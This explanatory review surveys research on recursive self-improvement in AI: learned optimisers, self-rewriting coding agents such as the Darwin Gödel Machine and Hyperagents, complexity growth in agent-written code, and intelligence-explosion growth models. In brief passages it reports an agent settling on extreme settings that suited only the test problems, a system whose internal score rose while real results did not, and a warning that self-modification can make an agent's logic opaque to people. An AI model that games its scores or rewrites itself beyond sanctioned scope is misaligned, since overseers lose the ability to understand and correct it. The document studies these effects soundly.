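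*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled this up much further than any earlier work. Training the optimiser took about 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million hours on one of Google's AI chips. Even with its step size tuned for each task, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same result on about half of 83 small test tasks, and more than sixteen times as many on 14% of the tasks. But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports that VeLO was no faster than competing optimisers on a standard benchmark, and notes that users have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will take.

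VeLO's performance fell the further a task was from those it had been trained on. It was worse than ordinary optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of nearly 200,000 steps or more. On a language model with eight billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser. Few of its training tasks had involved models with even 25 million parameters.

Training a learned optimiser now takes far less compute. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) argued that VeLO required too much compute to be practical to improve further, and trained an alternative in 24 GPU-hours. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) reduced this to 4.5 GPU-hours. Although their optimiser was trained on tiny image tasks, it beat both VeLO and AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times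 as large as the models in those tasks.

Much of this progress came from giving the outer loop less to learn. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and uses a key operation from Muon, a human-designed optimiser. In tests on a small language model, a version that learned only the direction of each change beat versions that also learned its size. The best network had eight units per layer. Versions with 16 or 32 did slightly worse, although they could express more rules.

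Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by changing its outer loop. The loop now often resumes from a saved point late in an earlier inner run, where learned optimisers tend to fail, rather than always starting from scratch. The optimiser also begins by imitating Muon and gradually switches to learning from its own results. Training it takes under seven GPU-hours. The resulting optimiser beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion. Learned optimisers now work on models much larger than those on which VeLO failed, though the best human-designed optimiser has also improved since 2022.

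### Optimisers that train themselves

In all these cases, a hand-designed optimiser ran the outer loop. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed it and let learned optimisers train one another:

1. The team created ten optimisers with random parameters.
2. Each one trained models on a wide range of tasks, and an optimiser from the same population used the results to adjust its parameters.
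3. About every three hours, the system compared two of the optimisers on 100 tasks. It kept the parameters of the better one, along with the optimiser that was training it.
4. Half the time, it then picked a different optimiser from the population to do the training. One time in ten, it also changed how many steps of a model's training came before each adjustment.

At first the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, because both they and the rules adjusting them were random. After several days they were about as good as Adam with one step size for every task. Better optimisers were also better at training optimisers, so improvement sped up. By the end of the ten-day run on 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam with its step size tuned separately for each task.

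This is a clear case of recursive self-improvement. Metz and colleagues show the acceleration in training curves, but don't give a growth rate or a point where it levels off. It must level off eventually, because the curves track training error, which has a minimum. The team also didn't run the outer loop with Adam for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment whether self-training was faster than the usual method. The optimisers kept the same structure throughout, so the system was learning to search a fixed space.

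Metz and Harrison's team later tested whether VeLO could train a new copy of itself. VeLO's training tasks had included training other learned optimisers, and it matched Adam at training a small, simple one. But when it trained the new copy on about 4,000 machines, the error fell at first and then training diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO made steady progress training an older, simpler optimiser at the same scale. These runs were too expensive to study carefully, but they fit the argument that a more complex system is harder to improve. The team concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach".

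### Searching for a learning rule

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimiser written as a short program, using 45 mathematical functions. With *F* functions, *V* variables and *A* inputs per line, there are roughly

*F*^*L* × *V*^(*AL*)

programs of *L* lines. If there are eight variables and two inputs per line, this comes to about 4 × 10³⁴ programs of ten lines, and every further line multiplies the number by 2,880. In a test of two million random programs, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

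Chen and colleagues therefore started evolution from AdamW. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only about a tenth of them, because the system detected programs equivalent to ones it had already scored. By the end, about 70% of program lines had no effect. The researchers allowed such lines because each mutation changed only one line, so lines that did nothing at first could become part of a larger change. When a search levelled off, restarting it from the best program so far brought further gains.

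Many programs overfitted the small tasks used in the search, so the team retested promising ones on tasks ten and then a hundred times as large. It then simplified the winner. Software removed the lines that had no effect, and the researchers deleted others that made no difference to quality and rewrote what remained. The result, Lion, moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by

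sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*),

where *g* is the current gradient and *m* is a running average of past gradients. Lion then updates *m* to 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*.

Lion needs less memory than AdamW. It cut the computation needed to train some image models to as little as a fifth, but on a very large text collection it predicted text no better than a standard optimiser. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. In early experiments, Lion's developers also added loops, conditions and the ability to define new functions. The AutoML-Zero team had hoped that loops and function calls would help, but they brought no improvement here, perhaps because good optimisers are too short to benefit from them.

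Other researchers have learned rules for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found that a rule learned only in toy environments carried over to Atari video games with moderate success. DiscoRL (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, learned from much richer environments. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a rule learned on 57 Atari games beat the hand-designed rules on those games and also worked on games it had not learned from. A second rule, learned in 103 more varied environments, was stronger still.

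Discovered rules therefore improved with more training environments, although two rules are too few to tell whether the gains shrink as environments are added. More environments give the outer loop better evidence about which rules work, but they don't add rules to choose from. They also require more computation. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the second rule took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, and the first needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. *GREMLIN* applies the same procedure to small, automatically generated games, with about 225 million steps. It used almost a fifth of those steps to measure how well the agents were doing.

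### Policies learned from human code

A pretrained language model can serve as a search policy without being trained on repeated searches. It has learned to predict how existing programs continue, so when it edits a program, it mostly proposes lines that a programmer might write.

Learning how to search can offset an enormous space. Blind search would need about 4 × 10³⁴ attempts to write one particular ten-line program in the language that Chen and colleagues used. A search guided by a model that gives each correct line a probability of one in four would need about a million. But if one of the ten lines is so unusual that the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the number rises to about 260 billion. A language model therefore handles new parts well when people have used similar ones before, but much less well when a good design depends on something unfamiliar.

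Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDiscover* that AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model in this way, improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also sped up the training of Gemini, the language model it uses. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

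These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. AlphaEvolve would need 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time. Faster training also allows more trials or cheaper models, but it improves the search policy only if the developers use the time saved to train a better model.

In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain. They had a coding agent write rules for how a language model should divide its effort among several attempts at a math problem. The search cost $39.90. At one setting, the resulting rule was as accurate as a common method that takes a vote among 64 answers, and it used about 70% fewer tokens.

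In early trials, however, the agent wrote rules with up to ten adjustable settings. It had only five rounds to explore them, and it settled on extreme values that saved tokens on the test problems but were unlikely to work well elsewhere. The researchers fixed this by requiring that one adjustable setting in each rule determine all the others. The agent could easily add options, but people had to limit them before it could search well.

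### Letting the agent run the search

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed algorithm selects which earlier programs the language model sees. AgentDiscover instead stores every idea, program and score in a database and lets the agent decide what to look up, what to test and when to change direction. When the agent gets stuck, or its working notes become too long to reread efficiently, a fresh agent takes over with the same database and any tools that earlier agents wrote.

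Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason not to fix the strategy in advance. They also cite a comparison in which none of 30 fixed strategies reliably beat a simple baseline. But an agent that switches between strategies is itself a search algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. Any advantage has to come from what the agent knows or learns about the particular problem.

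One test was to speed up a program on a simulated processor. The table gives the lowest number of processor cycles that AgentDiscover and the best of four rival systems reached with the same language model:

| Spending on the model | Best rival | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,225 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,153 | 976 |
| $75 | 1,119 | 973 |
| $100 | 1,098 | 960 |
| $118 | 1,098 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118, but it had most of its lead from the start, and its later gains were small. Each result comes from a single run. The agent could also write tools and run experiments before submitting a program, so the choice of strategy may explain only part of the lead. CORAL, a rival whose agents also direct their own search, reached only 1,148 cycles, worse than a system with much less freedom.

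A separate experiment tested whether the system could learn to search better. A second agent read the records of past sessions and wrote advice for the next one. The researchers copied unfinished searches at 15 points and continued each with and without the advice. The next agent beat the previous best within two attempts in 11 of the 15 cases with the advice and in 5 without it. After two more sessions, the advised search was ahead in 10 cases, level in 2 and behind in 3.

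This is good evidence that a search policy can improve during a search. However, the adviser, Claude Opus 4.6, was a stronger model than the agent doing the search, Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the benefit may have come from what the adviser already knew. The researchers also haven't analysed which strategies the agents use, so it is unclear whether the agents invent new ones or apply familiar ones at better moments.

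### Which has grown faster?

None of these studies measured a policy's lift while the system enlarged its own space, so the comparison has to be indirect. For programs that resemble human code, policies have improved far more than spaces have grown. Allowing one more line of code makes blind search for an optimiser thousands of times harder, but a language model may need only a few times as many attempts.

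Most of that advantage came from pretraining on people's work, not from the systems' own searches. Policies learned from search results have also improved, but usually in a space that people had fixed or deliberately narrowed. Policies failed when the space grew beyond what they had learned from, as with VeLO's largest models and the agent's ten settings. So policies have improved faster than spaces have grown when the designs were familiar, but there is no good evidence yet that a system can keep this up by itself as it moves into unfamiliar designs.

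## What happens when AI agents keep rewriting the same code?

When a coding agent edits its own scaffold (the software around its language model), each round starts from code from earlier rounds. The model usually stays the same, so any improvement has to come from the scaffold. An agent may get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting itself, and only better rewriting makes later rounds easier.

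### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with testing. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

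1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. A procedure that the agents can't change examines the parent's code and test records, and describes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
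5. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the software-repair tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and many paid calls to language models. Many of the changes resembled those Robeyns and colleagues' agent made to itself. For example, the DGM's agents learned to view selected lines and replace short pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

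In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, scores fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56 before rising above those of all earlier agents. The run was therefore still producing improvements in its last 24 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced more.

The experiments also included two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every change, however good the agents it was changing had become. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive lets the system escape a local optimum by returning to an older design and trying a different route.

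The comparison with the fixed-rewriter version is the better evidence on recursive self-improvement. Both systems could build on improved agents, but only the full system let those agents do the rewriting, and the full system kept improving for longer. However, this compares whole runs, and one lucky early tool can affect the rest of a run. Srikanth and colleagues also tested an improved agent directly against the one that had produced it, but the result was inconclusive.

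The DGM's changes also helped other language models, but how much they helped depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the increase was only from 23% to 33%.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the scores that earlier methods gave an agent with the best score among its descendants. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score explained at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores. Luck and the number of descendants also affect the best score, so some of the mismatch may be unrelated to the ability to rewrite code.

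Their system, HGM, instead evaluates an agent by the combined pass rate of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 30 of 100, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 60 of 100. On their own, A passes 60% and B passes 45%. But with descendants included, A's pass rate is 35% and B's is 57.5%, so HGM will usually extend B. This measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the team excluded the branch containing that descendant.

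Wang and colleagues ran HGM, the DGM and SICA, the method of Robeyns and colleagues, from the same starting agent. Each method could make up to 800 attempts at benchmark tasks:

| Method | SWE-bench score | Computing time (CPU-hours) | Polyglot score | Computing time (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | run broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
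| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The differences in score are small. HGM beat the DGM by only two of about 60 tasks on each benchmark. The saving in time is much larger, and some of it comes from starting new work whenever a processor is free. SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 attempts because its requests kept exceeding the language model's input limit.

In a longer run, HGM made 8,000 attempts across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. That is about half the gain of the short run from ten times as many attempts. The smaller gain may reflect diminishing returns, but the long run also started from a higher score and used a different set of tasks. On another benchmark, which the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so most of the improvement carried over.

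### Testing the part that proposes changes

Self-improving agents differ in which of their parts can change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls SICA the first fully self-referential coding agent, because one program both does the tasks and edits all of its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which mainly adds tools while it works on a software problem. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI uses records of past discoveries to practise and improve its search policy, without changing the underlying coding agent.

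*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) introduced an early system that selected directly for the ability to improve programs. The system started with a short "improver" program that used a language model to improve other code, then ran the improver on itself. It scored each new version by how well that version improved programs for other tasks. This avoids the DGM's assumption that skill at tasks and skill at rewriting go together, but scoring takes more work because each version has to improve several programs first.

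*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far of whether the proposing part improves. In the DGM, which Zhang also co-led, a fixed, hand-written procedure gave all the agents their instructions. A *hyperagent* is instead a single program with a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

The team let hyperagents improve themselves on two jobs: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. It then moved them to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent could no longer change itself, and had 50 rounds to improve the task agent. By moving only one of the two parts, the team could see which of them carried the benefit:

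| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Agents from the DGM gained nothing in a similar test, even though people had adapted the DGM's instructions to the two earlier jobs. The hyperagents had built their own tools to track scores and remember what had worked. One note recorded that accuracy in the paper-reviewing job had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier fix had gone too far. A meta agent that can read such a note is less likely to repeat the mistake.

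This comes close to Sunehag's test for recursive gain, since the improved meta agent achieved in 50 rounds what the original could not. But the task agents initially scored zero at grading because their answers were in the wrong format, so the first part of the gain may have been easy for any meta agent that detected the problem. And when both sets of hyperagents kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the original ones reached 61% and the transferred ones 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience clearly helped the transferred hyperagents early on, but it may not have raised the score they could eventually reach.

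Improvement was also much slower from a strong starting point. When the team gave a transferred meta agent a good grading program that people had designed, 200 rounds raised the program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. On coding, where the DGM's assumption is most plausible, hyperagents gained about as much as the DGM had. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, people set fixed rules for choosing parents and testing children.

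### More evidence for each change

The DGM and HGM typically base each rewrite on the record of a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare records. The agent may compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt at a task with one by an agent from another lineage.

Suppose a task depends on eight features of an agent and one of them is faulty. After a single failure, a random guess at the faulty feature is right one time in eight. If the agent also failed a second task that shares only two of those features, and the same fault caused both failures, a guess between those two is right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simple model of an agent as a list of features that are each right or wrong. The proof assumes the comparison between failures is sound. If different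 faults caused the two failures, the comparison points to the wrong features.

With the same open-weight language model, 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites, the new system, MGM, did better than HGM:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The agents that had evolved on Polyglot then attempted two other benchmarks without further changes. On the harder one, SWE-bench Pro, MGM's agent solved 26.7% of tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for HGM's. HGM's changes therefore improved performance on Polyglot but slightly reduced it on SWE-bench Pro, while MGM's improved it on both.

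Removing one type of comparison lowered MGM's Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing the other lowered it to 74.6%. The second score is below that of HGM, which makes neither type of comparison. Chance may therefore account for several points in results like these, and Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs.

In later rounds, an agent in this system has more records to compare, which can raise the hit rate. But as the agent improves, it has fewer failures to learn from. An agent that solves 93% of 60 tasks has only about four, and Liu and colleagues' model shows why the last failures may be rare. If an agent has 100 features and each task needs five of them to be right, an agent with ten faulty features fails about 41% of tasks, while an agent with one fails about 5%. The second agent needs about eight times as many tasks, or harder ones, to keep learning at the same rate.

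### The pattern in 1,250 papers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, about three-quarters of them posted in 2026. Nearly all study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. In practice, a self-improving agent almost always changes one component inside a sandbox while people keep the rest fixed. If that component can take only a limited range of forms, it can improve no further than the best form within that range.

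The gains also depend on the quality of the test. They are most reliable when a proof checker or running code determines what counts as better, and least reliable when a model evaluates its own work. In one case from the survey, an autonomous system spent several weeks adjusting the training of a 30-billion-parameter language model and came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. During the run, its internal score rose to record levels while its outside results did not improve, and the system detected this and stopped relying on that score.

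Other systems improved without developing better methods for improving. One industrial pipeline repeatedly retrained a model and preserved what the model had learned, but didn't record what worked in each round of training. In another study, agents progressed faster when given records of earlier failures, but the records could also keep capable agents close to approaches that others had already tried. Chen and colleagues suggest that mature self-improving systems may come to resemble a growing toolbox of tested procedures attached to a model whose own abilities grow much more slowly.

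The survey covers only published research, so it probably misses some of the most advanced work inside AI companies. Its papers were sorted automatically, and one person made all the corrections. Many studies support the overall pattern, but few ran long enough to show what happens to an agent's code after hundreds of changes.

### Lehman's law

Ordinary software has a much longer record of repeated change. In 1974 the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed a law of increasing complexity: a program becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless someone works to hold its complexity steady or reduce it. The law is a generalisation from experience, and it supports the first step of the argument for a slowdown, that improvement adds complexity. It also implies that a team can prevent the increase by doing this extra work.

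A self-rewriting agent that selects changes only by their effect on a task score has little reason to clean up tangled old code, because doing so seldom raises the score straight away and might break something. In their discussion of safety, the DGM's developers warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic increasingly complex and hard for people to understand.

### Projects that adopted an AI coding tool

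*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study matched 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how the two groups changed over the same period. For example, if complexity rose by 55% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a rise of about 41% (1.55 / 1.10 ≈ 1.41).

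In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from tools that check code for likely problems rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and these increases lasted longer. Complexity rose even after the researchers adjusted for the faster pace of work, so the larger amount of code can't explain all of the increase.

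A further analysis found that development slowed after warnings and complexity accumulated in a project's code. This is some of the most direct evidence for the complexity brake in AI-assisted programming, because it links complexity to slower work in the same projects.

The method assumes that, without Cursor, adopters would have followed the same path as the matched projects. But teams may be more likely to try a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work, which would temporarily increase their speed even without the tool. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Coding agents have also improved a great deal since early 2025, so the study's figures may be out of date, although later tests suggest that agents still tend to add complexity.

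### Agents that extend their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs in stages, building on their own earlier decisions. In one of the 36 problems, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. In later stages, the tool must also handle JavaScript and C++, match patterns in the structure of code, make automatic corrections, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. At each stage the agent sees only the new requirements and the code it has written so far, not the later requirements or the tests.

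The team measured *structural erosion*, the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few difficult functions. Each function gets a weight of

*C* × √*L*,

where *C* is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it, and *L* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with *C* above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten small functions that weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 50%. If the agent handles the next requirement by adding ten more paths and 44 lines to the large function, that function weighs 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

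Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote a separate, nearly identical block of code for each of seven settings.

Later stages were also harder for the agents. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, and the share of stages where agents passed all the tests of the main requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. Stronger models have since come out. The rising cost may have other causes besides erosion, because later programs are longer and some later requirements may be harder.

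One result suggests that messy code did not cause most of the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid redundant and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%. But it then passed every test in only 9.2% of stages, and each stage cost slightly more. Two other models also wrote cleaner code without passing more stages. The problems had only three to eight stages, so the benefits of cleaner code may not have had time to appear.

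For comparison, the team measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 34% in these projects and 68% in the agents' programs. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps are not equivalent, since each agent step is a whole new set of requirements, while the projects' steps are samples from their histories. Erosion rose in 53% of the GitHub projects, so people's code tends to deteriorate too, as Lehman's law predicts.

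### Rewriting instead of adding

Agents can also do the maintenance that Lehman's law calls for. Orlanski and colleagues found that when agents were instructed to write cleaner code, their programs usually started out better but still got worse over time. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code became cleaner between the first stage and the last.

An agent could also rewrite the whole program, which could reduce the slowdown if rewrites are cheap. In SlopCodeBench, the cost of each stage was about 20% higher than that of the stage before. At that rate, ten stages cost as much as 26 first stages. If a rewrite after the fifth stage brought the cost back to its starting level, the ten stages would cost as much as 15 first stages, plus the rewrite. The rewrite would therefore be worth doing if it cost less than 11 first stages. But a rewrite can't bring the cost all the way back, because the program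 still has to do everything that the first five stages added.

A rewrite doesn't always make a program simpler, though. For example, an agent that translates a program into another language piece by piece can carry over a tangled design.

An agent that replaces a working program can at least check the result by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Tests that check only a program's inputs and outputs remain useful even if the new version is in a different language. The agent can also learn from the old code how the program should handle many unusual cases, which the agents in SlopCodeBench had to guess.

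A self-improving agent has no finished successor to copy, but it could use the same approach to simplify itself between improvements, with its current version as the reference. Checking the result would be harder than checking a translation, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If two agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, their scores will typically differ by about nine percentage points through luck. A simplification that made the agent five points worse could easily go unnoticed in a test of that size.

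## How do growth models represent a growing design space?

Growth models predict how self-improvement would unfold over many rounds. Most specify how fast a system improves at each level of ability but have no separate term for the designs it could try next.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one of the simplest models in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

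**rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If each trial takes one unit of optimisation power, recalcitrance is 1 divided by the product of the hit rate and the average gain per hit. A system that enlarges its design space may therefore raise or lower its recalcitrance.

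According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Bostrom expected recalcitrance to depend on the method of improvement. Genetic enhancement of people, for example, would get easier as methods improved, then harder again. AI software might suddenly become easy to improve if researchers found one last key insight when everything else was ready. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall once AI reached human level, while optimisation power rose, fastest after the "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself.

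Before then, the feedback can be very weak. In the guide's example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save only 0.05% of their time.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) shows that the growth of intelligence depends heavily on whether recalcitrance changes with intelligence. Suppose optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, which initially grows by 10% a year. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles about every seven years. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. The first doubling then takes 10 years, the second 20 and the third 40. Benthall suggests search costs as one reason for such a rise, because a system finds the easy improvements first.

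### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced a more detailed model of technological progress in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* sets how productive each one is.
- *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast.
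- *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers apply this equation to AI. They let *A* stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a unit of computing power can do. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into the equation gives

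d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If *C* stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Greater efficiency provides more AI labour, which speeds up growth, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which slows growth. Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, slows if *λ* is smaller, and is exponential if they are equal.

For example, suppose *λ* is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

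| | *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.3 years | 75 years |

In the slower case, efficiency never stops rising. The amount added each year even grows, but it is a shrinking percentage of the total.

Ord notes that setting *L* equal to *C* × *A* leaves out human researchers, although more complicated versions include them. Because *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in how intelligent each AI is.

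### What *β* combines

For a self-improving system, *β* combines at least three effects. Using up good ideas raises *β*. New parts may also raise it by making the design more interdependent, but they lower it by creating new options. In the McNerney model, where only interdependence and the difficulty of each part matter, *β* equals *γd* if *A* is 1 divided by cost and progress is proportional to the number of attempts.

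Two systems can have the same *β* for different reasons. In this made-up example, the three effects add up to 0.7 in both:

| Contribution to *β* | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted ideas | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Interdependence from new parts | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Options from new parts | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total if the system stops adding parts | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With *λ* at 0.75, growth accelerates slightly in both systems. If they stopped adding parts, System 1 would start to slow down and System 2 would accelerate more. Even an accurate estimate of *β* therefore can't show whether enlarging the design space helps.

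The equation also keeps *β* the same at every level of *A*. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this kind can slow growth but never stop it. In a real design space, *β* might rise as good designs run out and then fall when a new kind of part appears. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent may be a small example of this, since its progress levelled off and then resumed after the researchers widened its space.

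### More combinations than anyone can test

Some economists model the supply of possible designs directly. In *Recombinant Growth*, Martin Weitzman (1998) treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new plant varieties that breeders make by crossing existing ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of new ideas than by the ability to turn them into something usable.

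Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out the mathematics. From *A* useful ideas, researchers can form *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 10,000 give about 50 million. If *H* new combinations become possible in some period, and researchers divide a budget *B* evenly among them, the number of new useful ideas is

*H* × *π*(*B*/*H*).

Here *π*(*x*) is the chance that a combination proves useful if researchers spend *x* on it. This chance is zero if they spend nothing and rises with spending, usually with diminishing returns.

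Suppose the stock of useful ideas grows by 10% per period, and the budget grows in proportion to the stock. With 100 ideas and a budget of 100, each period adds about 1,000 new pairs of ideas, and researchers can spend about 0.1 on each. With 10,000 ideas and a budget of 10,000, it adds about 10 million pairs, and they can spend only about 0.001 on each. When spending per pair is this low, the chance of success is roughly proportional to it. If there were twice as many pairs, each would get half the money and be half as likely to succeed, so researchers would find about the same number of useful ideas.

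In Weitzman's model, a larger design space helps until there are more combinations than researchers can develop. After that, growth depends on the research budget. If the budget keeps pace with knowledge, growth is exponential, even though the number of combinations grows much faster. Tsur and Zemel also let the economy choose how much to spend on research, and found that an economy capable of lasting growth can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital.

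The model assumes that, for the same spending, a combination of two recent ideas is as likely to succeed as a combination of two early ones. If a smaller share of combinations succeeded as the number of possible combinations grew, the same budget would produce fewer useful ideas.

### The best of *K* designs

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) lets combinations differ in quality. The paper repeats a question, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, about whether most possible combinations are "like chicken ice cream". Jones gives each combination a random productivity and assumes that people use only the best one they have tested.

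If blind search draws designs independently from any continuous distribution of quality, the chance that the next design beats the best so far is about 1/*K* after *K* tests, because each design is equally likely to be the best. This chance falls in the same way whether good designs are common or rare, but the size of each improvement depends on the distribution.

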